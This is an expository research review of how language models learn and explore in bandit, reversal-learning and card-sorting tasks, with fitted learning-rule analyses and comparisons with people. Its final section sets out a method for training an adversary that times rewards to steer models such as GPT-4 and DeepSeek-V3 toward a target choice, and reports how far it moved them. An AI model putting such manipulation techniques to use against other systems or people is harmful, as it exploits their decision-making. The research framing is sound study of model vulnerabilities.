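Temperature also adds randomness regardless of what the model still needs to learn. Unlike UCB's bonus, a higher temperature makes the model pick the other arm more often even after 50 tries of each. *DORA Explorer* reports that small models committed early to a poor arm at fixed temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1, with suffix failures in up to 95% of runs. At 1.5, there were fewer suffix failures, but the models no longer exploited the best arm consistently and gave more invalid answers. Lowering the temperature from 2 to 0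 over the run reduced regret compared with any fixed setting, though the models still did not settle reliably on the best arm.

These results are compatible with the March study. Temperature changes how often a model switches, especially above 1, but this is different from changing how it learns. In pilot bandit runs for their April study, Wang and colleagues found that lower temperatures did not improve performance and in several cases made the models choose the better option less often. They kept the default temperature of 1.

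*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) supports the same distinction. It tested open models in a game where the theoretically correct strategy was to choose Left 12.5% of the time. As the temperature rose, Gemma 4's immediate answers became less predictable, but its share of Left rose from 28.1% to 31.7%, further from the target. In a task that stated the strategy to play, however, raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1 reduced Qwen3.8's average error from 17.6 to 9.1 percentage points.

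### Fitting a learning rule to the choices

Counting switches describes behaviour without explaining it. To look for an explanation, psychologists often fit the Rescorla-Wagner model, a rule that Rescorla and Wagner published in 1972. It keeps an estimated value $V(a)$ for each arm and, after each trial, moves the chosen arm's value part of the way towards the reward $r_t$:

$$V_{t+1}(a) = V_t(a) + \alpha\,[r_t - V_t(a)]$$

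The difference in brackets is the prediction error, or how surprising the reward was. The learning rate $\alpha$ is the fraction of this error that the rule adds to the value. At $\alpha = 1$ the value becomes the latest reward, and at $\alpha = 0$ it never changes. The other arm keeps its old value.

A second rule, called softmax, turns the values into choice probabilities:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta V(a)}}{\sum_k e^{\beta V(k)}}$$

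Here $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. At $\beta = 0$ the chooser picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows it picks the higher-valued arm more consistently. This parameter belongs to the fitted model and is separate from the decoding temperature that an experimenter sets.

If two arms both start at a value of 0, the learning rate is 0.15 and the inverse temperature is 5, a reward of 1 from arm A raises A's value to 0.15. The probability of choosing A again is then $1/(1+e^{-0.75})$, or 68%, so a strong preference takes several rewards to build up. If A then gives no reward, its value falls to 0.1275 and the probability to 65%.

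Fitting the model means finding the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed choices most probable. In March, Wang, Ward and Zhang used a hierarchical version of this method, which estimates each run's parameters and how they vary across runs. The fitted learning rates were between 0.09 and 0.33. In nearly all combinations of model, payoffs and decoding setting, the inverse temperature was 5, the highest value the fit allowed.

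They attributed the rigid choices to a low learning rate and a high inverse temperature. A low learning rate means a few losses hardly change an arm's value, and with a high inverse temperature, a small lead in value is enough to keep the model on the same arm.

### Can the fitted model switch so rarely?

A fitted model should at least reproduce the behaviour it is meant to explain. For the equal-arm condition, we can check this approximately. Suppose that the researchers coded rewards as 0 and 1 and started both values at 0, as *Choice perseverance underlies pursuing a hard-to-get target in an avatar choice task*, a study of human choices, does. A model that stays on one arm will bring that arm's value to about 0.25, its average reward. The most favourable case for staying is that the other arm still has a value of 0. The probability of switching is then

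$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{5 \times 0.25}} \approx 0.22$$

The fitted model's chance of switching is higher still just after a loss. With a learning rate of 0.15, one unrewarded trial lowers the chosen option's value from 0.25 to about 0.21, which raises the chance of switching to 26%. Across the fitted range of learning rates, the chance is between about 24% and 30%. The language models switched after 3% to 9% of losses. Before the first reward, both values are 0, so the fitted model would switch half the time.

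Coding a loss as −1 and a win as +1, as the April study did, makes the mismatch worse. An arm that wins a quarter of the time then has an average reward of −0.5. If the other arm still has its starting value of 0, the fitted model should leave the familiar arm 92% of the time. With much larger rewards, such as 0 and 100, the model could switch very rarely at an inverse temperature of 5, but the estimate would then be unlikely to reach its upper limit.

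With either of the two common codings, therefore, slow learning and an inverse temperature of 5 do not explain the low switching rates. A value difference of 0.25 gives switching rates of 3% to 9% only if the inverse temperature is between about 9 and 14, so the limit of 5 was too low for these data. According to *The Importance of Constraint Smoothness for Parameter Estimation in Computational Cognitive Modeling* (2018), the change from exploratory to exploitative choices often falls between inverse temperatures of 0 and 10, so a limit of 5 excludes the upper half of the range where the parameter matters most.

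The April fits allowed higher inverse temperatures, and the estimates rose to 8.5. That study coded rewards as −1 and +1, which doubled the differences in value, so 8.5 corresponds to 17 on a 0-to-1 scale. The March learning rates are also hard to interpret, because they were adjusted to compensate for the cap on inverse temperature.

A direct check is to simulate choices from the fitted model and compare their loss-shift and win-shift rates with the language model's. If the simulated choices switch several times as often, the fitted parameters can still roughly summarize the data, but they don't explain why the language model repeated its choices.

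### A habit of repeating choices

The models may also have stayed on an arm simply because they had chosen it before, which psychologists call perseverance. This is plausible in a language model, whose prompt repeats the same arm's name on many lines, but the switching rates alone aren't enough to establish it.

*Centaur* (2024), which presents a model of human behaviour, compares it with a version of the Rescorla-Wagner model that has two terms for past choices:

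$$P(i) \propto e^{\,aV_i + bS_i + cI_i}$$

$V_i$ is the value of arm $i$, and $a$ acts as the inverse temperature. $S_i$ is 1 if arm $i$ was the last choice and 0 otherwise, and $I_i$ counts all earlier choices of that arm. If the two arms have equal values, $b = 3$ and $c = 0$, the chooser repeats its last choice with probability $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or about 95%, without having learned anything from the rewards. If $c$ is positive, the tendency to repeat an arm grows each time the chooser picks it.

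A mixture of value and habit would also explain the switching rates. In the equal-arm calculation above, the value difference just after a loss was about 0.21. If the inverse temperature stays at 5, adding a repetition term $b$ of about 1.3 to 2.4 lowers switching to the observed 3% to 9%. A smaller effect of value and a stronger habit could produce the same rates. Equal arms do little to distinguish these accounts, because the arm with the higher value is usually also the one the model chose last.

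The accounts differ in what should happen after a win. A model with a pure repetition habit would switch arms equally often after wins and losses, while a model that learns from reward would switch less often after a win. A model that prefers the first-listed arm would return to it immediately after an occasional choice of the second, whereas a model with a repetition habit would stay on the second.

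In their April study, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the inverse temperature reflects whatever makes choices consistent, including repetition that has nothing to do with value. They call for direct comparisons between the possible explanations for that consistency.

Leaving repetition out of a model can also distort its estimated learning rates. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, simulated choosers that had a learning rate of 0.5 for both good and bad outcomes and tended to repeat their choices. They fitted a model with separate learning rates for good and bad outcomes but no repetition term, and it wrongly estimated a higher rate for good outcomes. When a chooser stays after a loss out of habit, such a model fits the repeated choice as if the loss had barely lowered the arm's value.

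The opposite mistake is also possible. When the simulated choosers learned more from good outcomes than from bad ones, fitting a model with only a repetition term falsely indicated a habit of repeating choices. A hybrid model that allowed for both repetition and unequal learning recovered the true pattern in either case.

They also tested 143 people on a task that showed only the chosen option's outcome. Fitting the model without repetition suggested that people learned more from good outcomes than from bad ones. This difference disappeared in the hybrid model when its repetition term covered several past choices rather than just the last one. When they reanalysed two earlier datasets, the difference remained in one but not the other. Unequal learning can therefore be real, but fitting a model that ignores repetition isn't enough to show it.

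### Learning more from good news than from bad

This problem affects an earlier result about language models. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, 2024) tested Claude v1.3, a 2023 model, on imaginary slot machines. The task had four casinos with two machines each, and the model visited each casino 24 times. A win paid 50 cents. The researchers ran the task 50 times at temperature 0 and fitted separate learning rates for positive and negative prediction errors.

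The learning rates were 0.87 for outcomes better than expected and 0.10 for outcomes worse than expected. If a machine's estimated value is 25 cents, one win raises it to about 47 cents, while one loss lowers it only to 22.5 cents. It would take six losses in a row to undo the win.

Two variations changed the pattern. When the prompt also reported what the other machine would have paid, the model learned more from that machine's bad outcomes than from its good ones. When the prompt said that someone else had made some of the visits, good and bad outcomes from those visits had equally large effects. Schubert and colleagues interpret these results as a bias towards evidence that supports the model's own choices.

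Unequal updating may be useful, at least in tasks of this kind. Schubert and colleagues trained small networks specifically to earn as much as possible on such tasks, and these networks showed the same three patterns while outperforming Claude. The researchers leave open whether a language model would also update unequally where doing so reduces the reward.

Their fits had no repetition term, and a habit of repeating choices could produce all three patterns. Such a habit makes losses on the chosen machine look ineffective, and it does the same to gains on the other machine because the model fails to switch after them. Sugawara and Katahira found this false pattern in their simulations. Someone else's visits were split evenly between the machines, so the model's own habit would not make good and bad outcomes from those visits look unequal. Schubert and colleagues themselves note that some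 other process might explain the learning rates. *CogBench* (2024), a collection of psychology experiments for language models, measures what it calls optimism bias as the difference between the same two learning rates, so the same objection applies.

Results for newer language models vary more, partly because the estimates depend on what else the fitted model includes. When Wang and colleagues fitted two learning rates to Gemini-3-Flash's choices under one schedule of changing payoffs, they got 0.25 for wins and 0.26 for losses, which means no asymmetry. They then refitted the same choices with a version in which each outcome also moved the unchosen arm's value in the opposite direction. The learning rates became 0.38 for wins and 0.15 for losses, and the inverse temperature fell from 8.5 to 5.6. DeepSeek-V3.2's learning rate for losses was at most 0.03 in both versions, much lower than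 its rate for wins. Neither version included a repetition term, so even this more consistent result could partly reflect a tendency to repeat choices regardless of their outcomes.

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) fitted a richer model to Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices in a repeated game, with separate learning rates for wins and losses and a term for perseverance. Fitting a model with both features to the equal-arm bandit data would test more directly whether language models discount losses or mostly repeat earlier choices.

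## Comparing models with people, and changing the rewards midway

In a bandit task with fixed payoffs, old outcomes never become misleading, so a chooser that finds the better arm and then ignores all later feedback loses nothing. If the experimenter changes the payoffs midway, the chooser has to notice that what it learned no longer holds, which is harder after a long record of success.

Suppose an arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 for 50 trials and with probability 0.2 after that. Someone who averages all the rewards so far will estimate about 0.8 at the change and need another 50 trials to bring the estimate down to about 0.5. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule with a learning rate of 0.5, a single unrewarded trial lowers the estimate from 0.8 to 0.4. But the faster learner also overreacts to unrewarded trials that happen by chance before the change. The best learning rate depends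 on how often the reward probabilities change, so one that suits a fixed bandit may work poorly here.

### Reversal learning

In a reversal learning task, the chooser picks repeatedly between two options, one of which gives better rewards. At some point the experimenter swaps the rewards without saying so. The main measure is how many trials the chooser needs before it prefers the option that is now better.

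The task is easy when feedback is certain. *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) describes a version in which the correct option always gave a reward and the other never did. A single missing reward means that the options have swapped, so the best strategy is to stay after a win and switch after a loss. The 32 human participants typically made one error at each swap and recovered immediately, while three macaques needed several more trials.

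The same strategy does badly when rewards are probabilistic. If the options give rewards with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, switching after every loss earns about 68 rewards per 100 trials between swaps, compared with 80 for staying on the better option. A loss on the previously better option has probability 0.8 if the probabilities have swapped and 0.2 if they haven't, so each loss multiplies the odds of a swap by four. If the odds start at 50 to 1 against, a swap becomes the likelier explanation only after three losses in a row, so staying after one loss can be sensible.

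Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, used deterministic feedback but added a structure for the chooser to discover. Each trial shows one of four made-up words, such as "baf", and the answer is left or right. A correct answer pays $5 or $25 and a wrong one pays nothing. The correct answers for all four words flip together at unannounced points. After one error, a chooser who understands this can change the answers for the other three words without testing them.

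They gave the task to people, to commercial models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and to open models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A session passed if accuracy on the trial right after the first error was above chance. In passing sessions, people answered more than 90% of those trials correctly and the open models about 80%. These figures are similar partly because only sessions with above-chance accuracy on those trials passed. The share of sessions that passed is more informative, and it was lower for models than for people. Larger open models passed more often. The result for commercial models comes from only 27 sessions in total.

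### Card sorting and its unavoidable errors

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, which psychologists have used since the 1940s, also changes a rule without warning. The player matches each new card to one of four reference cards, for example one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. A card with three red stars goes with the first reference card if the rule is colour, the second if it is shape and the third if it is number. The player hears only whether the match was right or wrong. After a set number of correct matches in a row, the rule changes.

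A perseverative error is a wrong match that follows the old rule after a change. Every change causes at least one, because the player cannot know about the change until a match fails. (Cards that fit two rules at once complicate this slightly.) Two candidate rules then remain, and a guess between them is wrong half the time, so an ideal player makes one perseverative error and, on average, half an error of another kind per change. Psychologists often read many perseverative errors as a sign of rigidity, but a player whose errors are mostly perseverative may be rigid or nearly perfect. The rigid player makes more errors per change.

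*Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 30 people. When the model could reason first and received the cards as text, it completed five rules in 64 trials and made 6.3 perseverative errors, or about 1.3 per rule change. The people completed 4.7 rules and made 6.9 perseverative errors and 2.8 other errors.

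### The "near-optimal" result

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five models with 360 people on three tasks, with 120 people per task. The models were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The people were young adults with a mean age of 19, who took part at two Chinese universities.

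The Iowa Gambling Task is a bandit with four decks of cards and, in this study, 80 rounds. Decks A and B give larger rewards than C and D, but their penalties are large enough that C and D yield more in the long run. In the last ten rounds, people chose C or D 62% of the time, GPT-4o 71%, and the other four models 96% to 97%. Those four models scored close to UCB.

Options C and D are equally good, and people chose them about equally often. Claude chose D, which has rarer penalties, 88% of the time, while o4-mini chose C 80% of the time. These preferences differ from people's but don't reduce the models' rewards.

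The Cambridge Gambling Task shows players the odds, so it tests attitudes to risk and involves almost no learning. The player sees ten boxes, some red and some blue, guesses the colour of the one hiding a coin, and bets between 5% and 95% of their current points. All five models nearly always picked the more common colour. People raised their bets as the odds improved, whereas o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90% whatever the odds. Three models outscored people, GPT-4o matched them and Gemini did worse.

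Li and colleagues treat this steady betting as a sign of non-human decision-making. It is also close to their own benchmark, since always betting 95% on the likelier colour gives the highest expected score, but one wrong guess then loses 95% of the points. A player who instead wanted the fastest typical growth over many rounds would bet 20% when the boxes are split six to four and 80% when they are split nine to one. People's bets are closer to this pattern.

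In card sorting, the rule changed after eight correct matches in a row. Over 64 rounds, every model except DeepSeek-R1 made significantly more correct matches than people, and DeepSeek-R1 did as well as people. The other four models also made more perseverative errors than other errors, while people and DeepSeek-R1 made fewer.

An ideal player would make about six perseverative errors and four others in a game of this length, so the models' pattern is what good play should produce. Li and colleagues present it as another non-human feature, but the 30 people tested by Hao and colleagues showed it too. The extra errors that Li's participants made look more like lapses of attention or memory.

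### What the fitted numbers mean

The same study fitted a learning rule to the card-sorting choices. The rule divides the player's attention among three features: colour, shape and number. After a correct match, a fraction $r$ of the attention moves to the features that matched. After a wrong one, a fraction $p$ moves to the features that did not. Li and colleagues call $r$ sensitivity to reward and $p$ sensitivity to punishment.

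Reward sensitivity averaged 0.9974 in people and between 0.9995 and 0.9997 in four of the models, with DeepSeek-R1 lower at 0.9729. Punishment sensitivity was 0.92 in people and between 0.95 and 1.00 in the models. Both people and models therefore shifted nearly all their attention after a single outcome. The difference in reward sensitivity is up to 18 standard deviations, but only because the estimates within each group barely varied, so it is a poor measure of how differently the players behaved.

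A player can be highly sensitive to punishment and still make mostly perseverative errors, because players can react to a rule's failure only after it has failed, and the first failure counts as perseverative.

The fit to the Iowa task has a parameter that the study calls a learning rate, and all five models scored higher on it than people. In the equation, though, it is the fraction of a deck's old value that survives each round:

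$$E_j(t) = A \cdot E_j(t-1) + \delta_j(t)\,u(t)$$

Here $E_j$ is the value of deck $j$, $u(t)$ is how good or bad the latest outcome was, and $\delta_j(t)$ is 1 if the player chose that deck and 0 otherwise. A high $A$ means slow forgetting. With the human average of 0.71, an outcome from ten rounds ago keeps about 3% of its weight. With Claude's 0.94, it keeps about 55%, roughly the same as under the Rescorla-Wagner rule with a learning rate of 0.06. This result agrees with the low learning rates that Wang, Ward and Zhang fitted to their bandit data, even though one paper reports "high" rates and the other "low" ones. Long memory helps in the Iowa task because the decks never change.

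The comparison with people was also uneven, because the models' prompts listed every earlier choice and outcome while people had to rely on memory. In card sorting, the prompts also included the model's earlier reasoning. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, measured how much such a record helps. They scored card sorting by dividing the number of correct matches needed to complete a rule by the number of guesses used. Eleven people averaged 0.78 from memory and 0.84 when they could see the history.

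That study also tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The best models reached or exceeded the human range on text versions of the task, but did worse when the cards were shown as images. Weaker models made most of their errors on images after finding the right rule, when they stopped following it or went back to a rule that had already failed.

### When payoffs drift

In card sorting, an error reveals the change, but payoffs can also change for options the chooser isn't trying. Zhang and colleagues tested this with four arms whose average rewards drifted over 300 rounds. Apart from random movement, an arm's lead over the long-run average of 50 halved about every 42 rounds, so a good arm rarely stayed good. An arm that had long been poor could become the best, and the chooser could discover this only by trying it again.

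One study compared 31 people with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and three reasoning models. It fitted each group's choices with a choice model that had one bonus for uncertain arms and another for repeating the last choice. People sought out uncertain arms. They also tended to repeat their last choice, as if that arm were worth about 5 points more than it was. They still had the lowest regret of any group, and lower regret than the standard bandit algorithms, so some repetition is compatible with adapting well.

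The models without reasoning had negative uncertainty bonuses, meaning they tended to avoid the arms they knew least about. Reasoning raised the bonus and lowered regret, in some conditions to near the human level, but the models still explored less effectively than people. On the fixed two-armed bandit, though, some reasoning models sought uncertainty at least as much as the 45 human participants did. That task was also much shorter and had fewer arms, so drift may not account for the whole difference.

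### Gathering evidence and using it

A person or model may choose badly because it collects poor evidence or because it draws poor conclusions from good evidence. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses a game designed to separate the two. One of four buttons shows red with probability 0.9, and each of the others does so with probability 0.5. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. Presses earn nothing, so the player has no reason to exploit a button. On some rounds the game blocks up to three buttons, which forces the player to consider alternatives.

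Each of the four buttons starts with a 25% probability of being the biased one, and each outcome changes the probabilities by a known amount. From that starting point, one red from button A raises its probability to 37.5%, or one green lowers it to about 6%. The researchers could therefore compute the best possible play exactly, and this strategy finds the biased button in 67.8% of games. The 46 people who completed the study found it in about 61%, as did the best model, GPT-5 mini with extended reasoning.

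Guiomar and colleagues divided a player's shortfall into two parts by keeping the player's presses and replacing the final answer with the most probable button given what the player had seen. Any shortfall from 67.8% in this version's score is due to poor sampling, and the further drop to the player's actual score is due to poor inference.

Extended reasoning reduced the loss from poor inference by an average of 10.9 percentage points across eight models, but the loss from poor sampling by only 3.0 points. With extended reasoning, several models drew conclusions at least as well as people, but every model still sampled worse, significantly so in all but one condition. The biased button never changes during a game, so this task doesn't test reversal. But as in the drifting bandit, reasoning helped models use the evidence they had more than it helped them decide what to look at next.

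### Centaur after the reversal

Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 that Binz and colleagues trained on human choices from 160 experiments, partly so that researchers could try out new studies on simulated participants. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested it on a reversal task of a type included in its training data. One option gave a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and the probabilities swapped after trial 50. Each model played 32 runs.

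On average, Centaur shifted only weakly towards the newly better option. In some runs it kept choosing the original option to the end, and in others it chose each option between 40% and 60% of the time, as if choosing at random. Llama 3.1 without the extra training reversed its preference more clearly.

Yet Centaur was better than Llama at predicting an adaptive player's next choice. Namazova and colleagues explain that in a prediction test, the model is given the player's real history before each guess, so a rule that repeats the player's last choice will be right on most trials and wrong mainly when the player switches. When the same rule has to produce a whole run by itself, it uses its own earlier choices and may repeat them forever. Training on prediction could therefore have taught Centaur to copy the recent past, though the experiment doesn't establish this as the cause.

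The researchers used the Rescorla-Wagner rule to simulate the player that Centaur had to predict. The failed runs show that Centaur can ignore a large change in reward, but the test doesn't measure how far it is from human performance on this task. For card sorting, the researchers had data from 375 students. Centaur made substantially more perseverative errors than the students did and abandoned a correct rule more often.

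### Near-optimal or rigid?

More ordinary models than Centaur have also looked inflexible. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) tested six open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families on card sorting. The models sorted 27% to 44% of cards correctly, compared with 70% to 80% for people in earlier studies. Between 31% and 50% of their answers were perseverative errors, far more than the one per rule change that good play requires, and these errors did not become rarer as the new rule continued. The table compares these results with the others in which the rewards or rules changed.

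| Test | Models | Feedback | Reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, card sorting | GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 | Certain | Yes | As good as people or better |
| Hao and colleagues, card sorting as text | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Certain | No | 0.3 to 0.5 rules completed |
| The same | The same | Certain | Yes | 4.6 to 5.0 rules completed |
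| de Langis and colleagues, card sorting | Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen2 | Certain | No | 27% to 44% correct |
| Zhang and colleagues, drifting bandit | o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Slightly noisy | Yes | Less effective exploration than people |
| Wang and colleagues (April 2026), changing payoffs | DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5.2 | Chancy | No | Switched after 4% to 24% of losses |
| Namazova and colleagues, reversal | Centaur | Chancy | No | Some runs never switched |

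The best-supported explanation is whether the models had room to reason before answering. Hao and colleagues used the same models and task and changed only whether the prompt asked for an immediate answer or for reasoning first. Reasoning first raised the models from completing almost no rules to the human level. Each condition had only ten runs per model, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. The pattern also held when they rewrote the cards as alien planetary systems, so it is unlikely that the models had just memorised a famous test.

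Without reasoning, these models made 10 to 16 perseverative errors per run and 23 to 30 other errors. They mostly failed to find a rule at all, so "rigid" describes their failure poorly. De Langis and colleagues had withheld reasoning because the human versions of their tests demand quick answers. That makes the comparison with people defensible, but it doesn't show what the same models could do when allowed to reason.

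A warning in the prompt doesn't explain the conflict, because both studies gave one. Li and colleagues told the models and the people that the rule changes periodically and that errors mean it is time to adjust. De Langis and colleagues also announced that the rule would change, but their models still did badly.

Several models adapted well when the rewards changed in card sorting, so changing rewards aren't a problem for models in general either. It matters more whether the model can easily notice the change. In card sorting, a failed match makes it obvious. In the drifting bandit, a model gets no signal when an arm it has neglected improves, and even reasoning models struggled there. Noise can't be the main difficulty in that task, because an arm's average typically drifted four to five times as far as the random variation in a single payout.

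The effect of probabilistic feedback is still unclear. The two tests with the clearest reversals under probabilistic feedback did not let models reason, while the tests in which models adapted best combined reasoning with deterministic feedback. Models may have switched rarely in the probabilistic tests because they could not reason, because they were unsure whether a loss meant anything, or because they tend to repeat their choices.

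Model generation is confounded with the same factors. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, sorted cards at about the human level when it could reason, so that task doesn't require a newer model. Zeng and Wang found that larger open models adapted more often, which suggests that capability matters when the model has to answer immediately. The newest models in these reversal and card-sorting tests date from late 2025. To separate the remaining explanations, researchers would have to test one current model on both a deterministic and an 80/20 reversal, with and without reasoning, and give the same tasks to people who can see their full history.

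## Training an adversary that chooses the rewards

In the tests so far, the experimenter fixed the payoff rules before the run began, even when they included a swap or a drift. A program can instead set the rewards trial by trial to steer the chooser toward one arm. A chooser that rarely returns to an arm it has given up on should be easy to steer.

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, developed a method for training such a program, which they call an adversary, and tried it on people. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, applied the method to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3. (This group overlaps with the one behind the March 2026 bandit study, but not with the Zhang and colleagues who tested the drifting bandit.)

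### A budget of 25 rewards per arm

Both studies use the two-armed bandit task with 100 trials from Dan and Loewenstein's *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). Before each choice, the adversary decides whether each arm will give a reward on that trial. The chooser then picks an arm and sees only whether that arm gave a reward. The adversary's task is to get the chooser to pick one of the arms, called the target.

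The adversary must place exactly 25 rewards on each arm. Without this limit, its task would be trivial, since it could reward every choice of the target and never reward the other arm. In the human study, the software enforced the limit directly. Once an arm had received 25 rewards, it got no more, and if an arm still needed $k$ rewards with $k$ trials left, it got one on every remaining trial.

The adversary therefore controls only the timing. That still leaves a lot of freedom, because the number of ways to place the rewards is

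$$\binom{100}{25}^2 \approx 6 \times 10^{46}$$

Dan and Loewenstein compare the problem to organising a seminar course with a limited number of interesting guest lecturers. The organiser doesn't have enough of them for every week, but can schedule them so that students keep coming.

### From recorded choices to a trained adversary

The method begins with runs that have no adversary. Zhang and colleagues told each language model that it was a space explorer looking for gold coins on planet X or planet Y, and each prompt listed the model's earlier choices and their outcomes. Each planet yielded gold with probability 0.25. The researchers recorded 100 runs of GPT-4 and 200 of each other model. Dezfouli and colleagues used existing records from 484 people.

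These records serve to train a learner model, a small network that predicts the chooser's next choice. It is a recurrent neural network, which reads a run one trial at a time and carries a list of numbers, its internal state, from each trial to the next:

$$x_t = f_\Theta(x_{t-1},\, a_{t-1},\, r_{t-1},\, o_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the internal state, $a_{t-1}$ and $r_{t-1}$ are the previous choice and its reward, $o_t$ is anything else the chooser sees before choosing, and $\Theta$ stands for the network's weights. A softmax layer turns the state into a probability for each arm. Training looks for the weights that minimise

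$$L(\Theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log \pi_t^n(a_t^n)$$

where $\pi_t^n(a_t^n)$ is the probability that the network gave to the choice that chooser $n$ actually made on trial $t$. A choice to which the network gave probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to this loss, and one to which it gave 0.5 adds 0.69. The network for human choices was tiny, with Dezfouli and colleagues settling on a state of ten numbers. Unlike the Rescorla-Wagner rule, it doesn't assume any particular way of learning. If people tend to alternate, or a language model prefers planet Y, the network can pick that up from the records.

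The learner model then takes the chooser's place while the adversary trains. Dezfouli and colleagues trained adversaries for up to 900,000 iterations, which would have been far too slow with real people. When the chooser is a commercial language model, each simulated trial saves a call to the provider.

The adversary is a reinforcement-learning program that earns a point each time the learner model picks the target, and it is trained to maximize its total over the whole run. On each trial, it places a reward on both arms, the target only, the other arm only, or neither. It bases this choice on the learner model's internal state and current choice probabilities, the trial number, and how many rewards it has already placed on each arm.

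Deep Q-learning, the training method, estimates a value $Q(s,u)$ for each option $u$ in each situation $s$. This is the number of points that the adversary can expect from then on if it takes option $u$ now and chooses well afterwards. The method is "deep" because a neural network estimates these values. A table would not work, because the learner model's internal state can take endlessly many values. After each simulated trial, training moves the estimate towards

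$$y = r + \gamma \max_{u'} Q(s', u')$$

where $r$ is 1 if the learner model picked the target and 0 otherwise, $s'$ is the next situation, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The chooser sees a reward only after choosing, so a reward can't affect the choice on the same trial. Its effect on later choices comes in through the second term. So does the cost of spending it, since the next situation has one reward fewer left to place. This is how the adversary can learn to save rewards for when they are most useful.

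After training, the adversary plays against the real chooser. The learner model, which made the choices during training, now takes the real choices and outcomes as input, updates its internal state, and passes that state to the adversary, which chooses the next rewards. A language model under attack receives only the usual text about whether its choice was rewarded. The attack doesn't use the language model's weights or token probabilities, so anyone who can record a model's choices and control its rewards could mount it.

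In the human study, the adversary had to assign rewards before the chooser picked an arm. Otherwise, it could have put all 25 of the other arm's rewards on trials where the chooser had just picked the target, and the budget would not have constrained it. Zhang and colleagues' general description is less clear, because in it the adversary receives the model's actual choice before setting the reward. But they also report that the adversary placed the other arm's rewards on trials where it predicted the model was unlikely to pick that arm, which suggests that it assigned rewards before the choice in their bandit task too.

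### How the other arm's rewards go unseen

Suppose a model picks the target with probability 0.97 on every trial. The adversary still has to place 25 rewards on the other arm, but the model will collect on average only

$$25 \times 0.03 = 0.75$$

of them. In about 47% of runs ($0.97^{25}$), it won't see any. Both research groups call this "burning" rewards, since the adversary uses up its quota for the other arm without the chooser noticing.

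Burning keeps a preference going, but the adversary has to create that preference first. In this calculation, the model also collects about 24 rewards from 97 tries of the target, so each arm pays on a quarter of the tries. A chooser that compared averages would have no reason to favour either arm. The adversary gets around this by placing rewards according to what the chooser is likely to do next. Here is an invented stretch of eight trials:

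| Trial | Predicted chance of target | Reward on target? | Reward on other arm? | Choice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Yes | No | Other | Nothing |
| 2 | 0.55 | Yes | No | Target | Reward |
| 3 | 0.80 | Yes | No | Target | Reward |
| 4 | 0.92 | No | Yes | Target | Nothing |
| 5 | 0.90 | No | Yes | Target | Nothing |
| 6 | 0.85 | Yes | No | Target | Reward |
| 7 | 0.94 | No | Yes | Target | Nothing |
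| 8 | 0.91 | No | Yes | Target | Nothing |

The adversary placed four rewards on each arm. The chooser saw three rewards in seven tries of the target and none in its single try of the other arm, which makes the target look clearly better.

Dezfouli and colleagues found these tactics when they simulated the adversary against the learner model of human choices. The adversary often opened with a series of rewards on the target, then rewarded it only occasionally to save the rest. When the simulated chooser switched to the other arm, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. One simulated chooser tended to return to the target immediately after trying the other arm and getting no reward, so the adversary placed a reward on the other arm just after each such try, when the chooser was about to leave it.

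### How far the target share moved

The table shows how often each chooser picked the target. The last column gives the proportion by which choices of the other arm fell under the adversary. Dezfouli and colleagues assumed the starting value of 50% for people because both arms had the same number of rewards.

| Chooser | Without adversary | With adversary | Other-arm choices removed |
|---|---|---|---|
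| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38% | 94% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% | 87% |
| 157 people (2020) | 50% (assumed) | 70% | 40% |

The target was always planet X. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 had preferred planet Y in the ordinary runs, so the adversary had to overcome that preference. The 70% for people is below the 76% the adversary achieved against the learner model of human choices.

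In the ordinary runs, people often switched planets after several unrewarded trials in a row. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 instead explored briefly, settled on one planet once it had given a reward, and then rarely left it. GPT-3.5 also tended to settle, but it occasionally switched later, particularly after a series of losses. When the adversary chose the rewards, GPT-3.5 began to switch again after the target's rewards had run out, which the other three models seldom did.

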